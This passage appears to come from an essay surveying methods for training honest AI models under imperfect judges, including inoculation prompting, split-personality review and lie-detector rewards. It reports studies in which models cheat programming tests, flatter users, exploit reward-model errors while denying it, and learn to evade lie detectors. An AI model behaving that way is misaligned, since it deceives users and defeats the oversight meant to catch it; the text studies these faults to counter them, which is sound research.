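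The second experiment trained Llama 3.1 8B on articles written with one of four political slants, each labelled with its slant, and then asked it to write for an unbiased judge. Another model rated 64.8% of its pairs of responses as even-handed, compared with 49.8% for a model trained without labels and 82.0% for the model before any training on slanted articles. The labels therefore made up for less than half of the damage, and leaving out the articles would have worked better. Training did reduce refusals, from 8.7% of responses to 0.5%. The rater was closely related to the model that wrote the articles, and Harris and colleagues treat the result as evidence only of the effect's direction, not its size.

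Harris and colleagues consider the objection that developers may describe the judge wrongly, and reply that describing a judge's faults is easier than removing them. That seems right for a fault as simple as suggestibility, but a developer can't describe a fault that nobody has noticed. They also consider the objection that a model may use the label only as a clue to which real judge it faces. No real judge is perfect, so the model might ignore a label that describes a perfect one. Harris and colleagues think a model has some reason to take even hypothetical judges seriously, but are uncertain. Højmark and colleagues kept claims about graders out of their prompts partly because a capable model might not believe those claims.

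The reward in the addition experiment also depended on the true sum. For every label below 67%, training rewarded the model for correcting mistakes, so it had plenty of practice answering honestly. In the vault example, developers could label some training cases "the judge has one camera" and others "the judge has ten", then ask for answers that would satisfy a judge who knows where the diamond is. But a reporter that simulates a person with many more cameras would fit the same training data and still miss a theft that no camera can show.

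### Asking for the fault during training

Inoculation prompting is similar, but the prompt describes the unwanted behaviour instead of the judge. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) took training examples that contained a fault and changed the prompts to ask for that fault. If the example solutions to a programming problem pass one test by cheating, the prompt asks for code that passes only that test. The model can then learn from the examples without learning to cheat by default. Developers remove the request after training.

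In the programming experiment, every training solution was a cheat, but two of the four inoculating prompts still produced models that solved more problems correctly than the original model. In the sycophancy experiment, a small model was trained on conversations in which it praised users whose answers were always right. It began agreeing with wrong answers too, but less often if its training prompts had stated that the user was correct. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence with "Respond" in place of "Behave". Training with prompts that asked for praise made the model praise users less afterward, but most of these prompts did not reduce its agreement with wrong answers.

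Prompts that bring out the fault more strongly before training usually inoculate better, so developers can choose one by testing candidates before training. They still have to know what the fault is. Inoculation may also wear off with longer training, and it left two of the six models tested more willing to misbehave when asked.

Work from 2026 has found that the fault often survives inoculation but is harder to see. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) examined how fine-tuning on narrow examples can make models misbehave more broadly. Inoculated models gave misaligned answers 6% of the time, compared with 11% for the others, but some harmless-looking instructions raised the rate again, including one to act as a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. In another experiment from the paper, training led models to identify themselves as Hitler. After training with one inoculating prompt, none of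 the models did this in normal use, but the rate was 90% when the prompt was used again.

*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) treats the inoculating prompt as a trigger that the model has learned, and tries to fix this by training the model, after inoculation, to answer with the prompt as it would without it. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) moves inoculation earlier, to a stage between general training and fine-tuning. This lowered the rate of misaligned answers from 49% to 21% on tasks like those used in fine-tuning, and from 41% to 17% on other tasks. Ordinary inoculation prompting did better on the first kind of task and about as well on the second.

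For latent knowledge, developers could try to inoculate a reporter against simulating people. During training, the prompt would ask the reporter to answer as someone who saw only the video would, and developers would drop that request afterwards. Every label, including the mistaken ones, would then be a correct response to its prompt. But the training would contain no examples of how to answer without the request, so those answers would depend on the reporter's existing habits. A language model may have a habit of answering honestly that is worth protecting, but a reporter built from scratch has no such habit.

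### A second voice that reviews the first

Developers could also leave the model's answers alone and train a separate voice to comment on them. *Split Personality Training* (Dietz, Wale and colleagues, 2026) does this by adding a small set of weights that can be switched on and off. The weights are off while the model answers, so training the second voice can't change the answers. The researchers then switch the weights on, and the second voice reviews the answer and ends with a pass or a fail.

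The difficult part is finding reviews to train on. If an outsider who sees only the answer could have written all of them, the second voice can score perfectly by simulating that outsider, without using anything the model knows about itself. The researchers therefore used a reviewer that knew more. They gave a model the same task under a neutral prompt and under one that encouraged misbehaviour. For example, the task might be to comment on an essay, with the second prompt adding an instruction not to upset the writer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the review after seeing both prompts and both answers, so it could tell what the instruction had changed. The researchers tried to keep only examples in which the misbehaviour wasn't obvious from the prompt or the answer.

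The method was tested on the auditing game's Llama 3.3 70B model, which exploits invented reward-model errors and denies doing so.

| Who reviewed the answers | Exploiting answers caught | Clean answers passed |
|---|---|---|
| **The model itself** | 0% | 100% |
| **An ordinary Llama 3.3 70B** | 46.1% | 98.3% |
| **The second voice** | 96.6% | 95.3% |

Overall accuracy was 96%, whether or not the training included examples related to reward hacking. The written reviews often identified the particular mistake the answer exploited, such as a supposed bias toward country populations.

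The comparison with ordinary Llama doesn't show that the second voice can tell why the model wrote what it wrote. The second voice shares the trained model's knowledge of the invented mistakes, which ordinary Llama lacks, so it could catch an exploiting answer just by recognising the mistake, as an outsider with the same list would. Catching these answers is still a success, because the model had refused to reveal the list.

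Dietz and colleagues tried to measure this separately. They trained a second voice for Google's Gemma on Gemma's own answers, then tested it with the prompts swapped, so that answers written under a neutral prompt appeared under a biased one and vice versa. Accuracy fell by 9.2 percentage points. When they repeated the test with answers from another model, Qwen, whose reasoning Gemma could have no inside knowledge of, accuracy fell by 4.5 points. They attribute the 4.7-point difference to Gemma's knowledge of its own reasoning, but call the estimate approximate. The gap might also partly reflect other differences between the two models' answers.

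The second voice's training didn't carry over to one kind of fault, invented statistics. It was very bad at reporting these unless its training included them, perhaps because a model can make up a number without representing it as false. In that case, even an honest voice couldn't report the invention.

This method has one advantage over the others: researchers know the correct label even when nobody could tell it from the answer, because the label depends on what they did to the model. The trusted operator in Christiano and colleagues' story has the same advantage and the same limit, since people can't stage a theft that they don't know how to commit. Developers would have to hope that honesty about staged faults extends to faults they can't stage. The failure with invented statistics is a reason for caution, since people could have checked those.

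### Rewarding answers that pass a lie detector

The impossibility theorem concerns feedback that depends only on what an agent does. A lie detector that reads a model's activations uses information beyond the model's behavior, so developers might lower the reward for any answer it flags. The model can then get more reward by lying less or by lying in ways the detector misses.

In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025), Cundy and Gleave found that training with a lie detector can make a model honest or teach it to evade the detector. Honesty was more likely when the detector caught a large share of lies, when training kept the model close to its starting point, and when the model learned from a fixed collection of answers rather than trying out new ones.

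For example, suppose an honest answer earns a reward of 1, while a pleasing lie earns 3 if the detector misses it and −1 if the detector catches it. If the detector catches a share t of lies, a lie earns 3 − 4t on average, so honesty earns more only if t is above 50%. A detector that catches 60% of lies is enough to favor honesty at first. But if the model experiments and finds a kind of lie that the detector catches only 10% of the time, that kind earns 2.6 on average. Keeping the model close to its starting point makes it less likely to find such lies.

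Such lies probably exist for most detectors. When Cundy and Gleave examined theirs on one example, its output depended heavily on whether the response was true but also somewhat on superficial features, and they could write a response by hand that fooled it.

A detector that picked up a model's internal signs of lying could catch lies even on questions that no human can judge. But failure would be hard to notice on those questions, because an honest model and one that had learned to evade the detector would both pass the detector's check. Developers could keep a second detector out of training to tell the two models apart, although a lie that evades one detector may evade the other.

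### Asking a forecaster for both the ruling and the event

These methods all change what a model learns, so they don't work on a human trader, who already wants money. Telling a trader to imagine an ideal resolver doesn't change who decides the payout. An AI forecaster is different, because developers could tell it during training who resolved each question.

In the earlier example of a region with little press coverage, half of the events happen, but a resolver that searches the news rules "yes" on only 20% of the questions. Suppose a careful investigator replaces this resolver on a random tenth of the questions. A forecaster that isn't told who resolves each question learns to report 0.9 × 0.20 + 0.1 × 0.50 = 23%. A forecaster that is told learns to report 20% for the news search and 50% for the investigator. Users can then get the 50% forecast by telling it that the investigator will resolve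 the question, even if the investigator never will.

Developers could also ask the model for two probabilities each time, one for the ruling and one for the event. They would score the first against every ruling and the second only against the investigator's findings. The model could then use everything it learns about the resolver in the first forecast without distorting the second. Developers could also use the unchecked rulings, which they had to discard when only checked answers earned a reward. Separate forecasts would also keep readers from mistaking one probability for the other. After Strategy's filing, a good pair would have been close to 100% for a May sale and perhaps 12% for a "Yes" ruling.

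The second number is only as reliable as the investigator, and training does not reward accuracy on the kinds of questions that no investigator can settle.

A tournament could also ask people for the probabilities of both the event and the ruling. If only the ruling counts towards the score, most people have no reason to lie about the event, but they have little reason to think hard about it. A trader with a large position might also misstate the event's probability to move the price. Occasional checks on the event would help here too.
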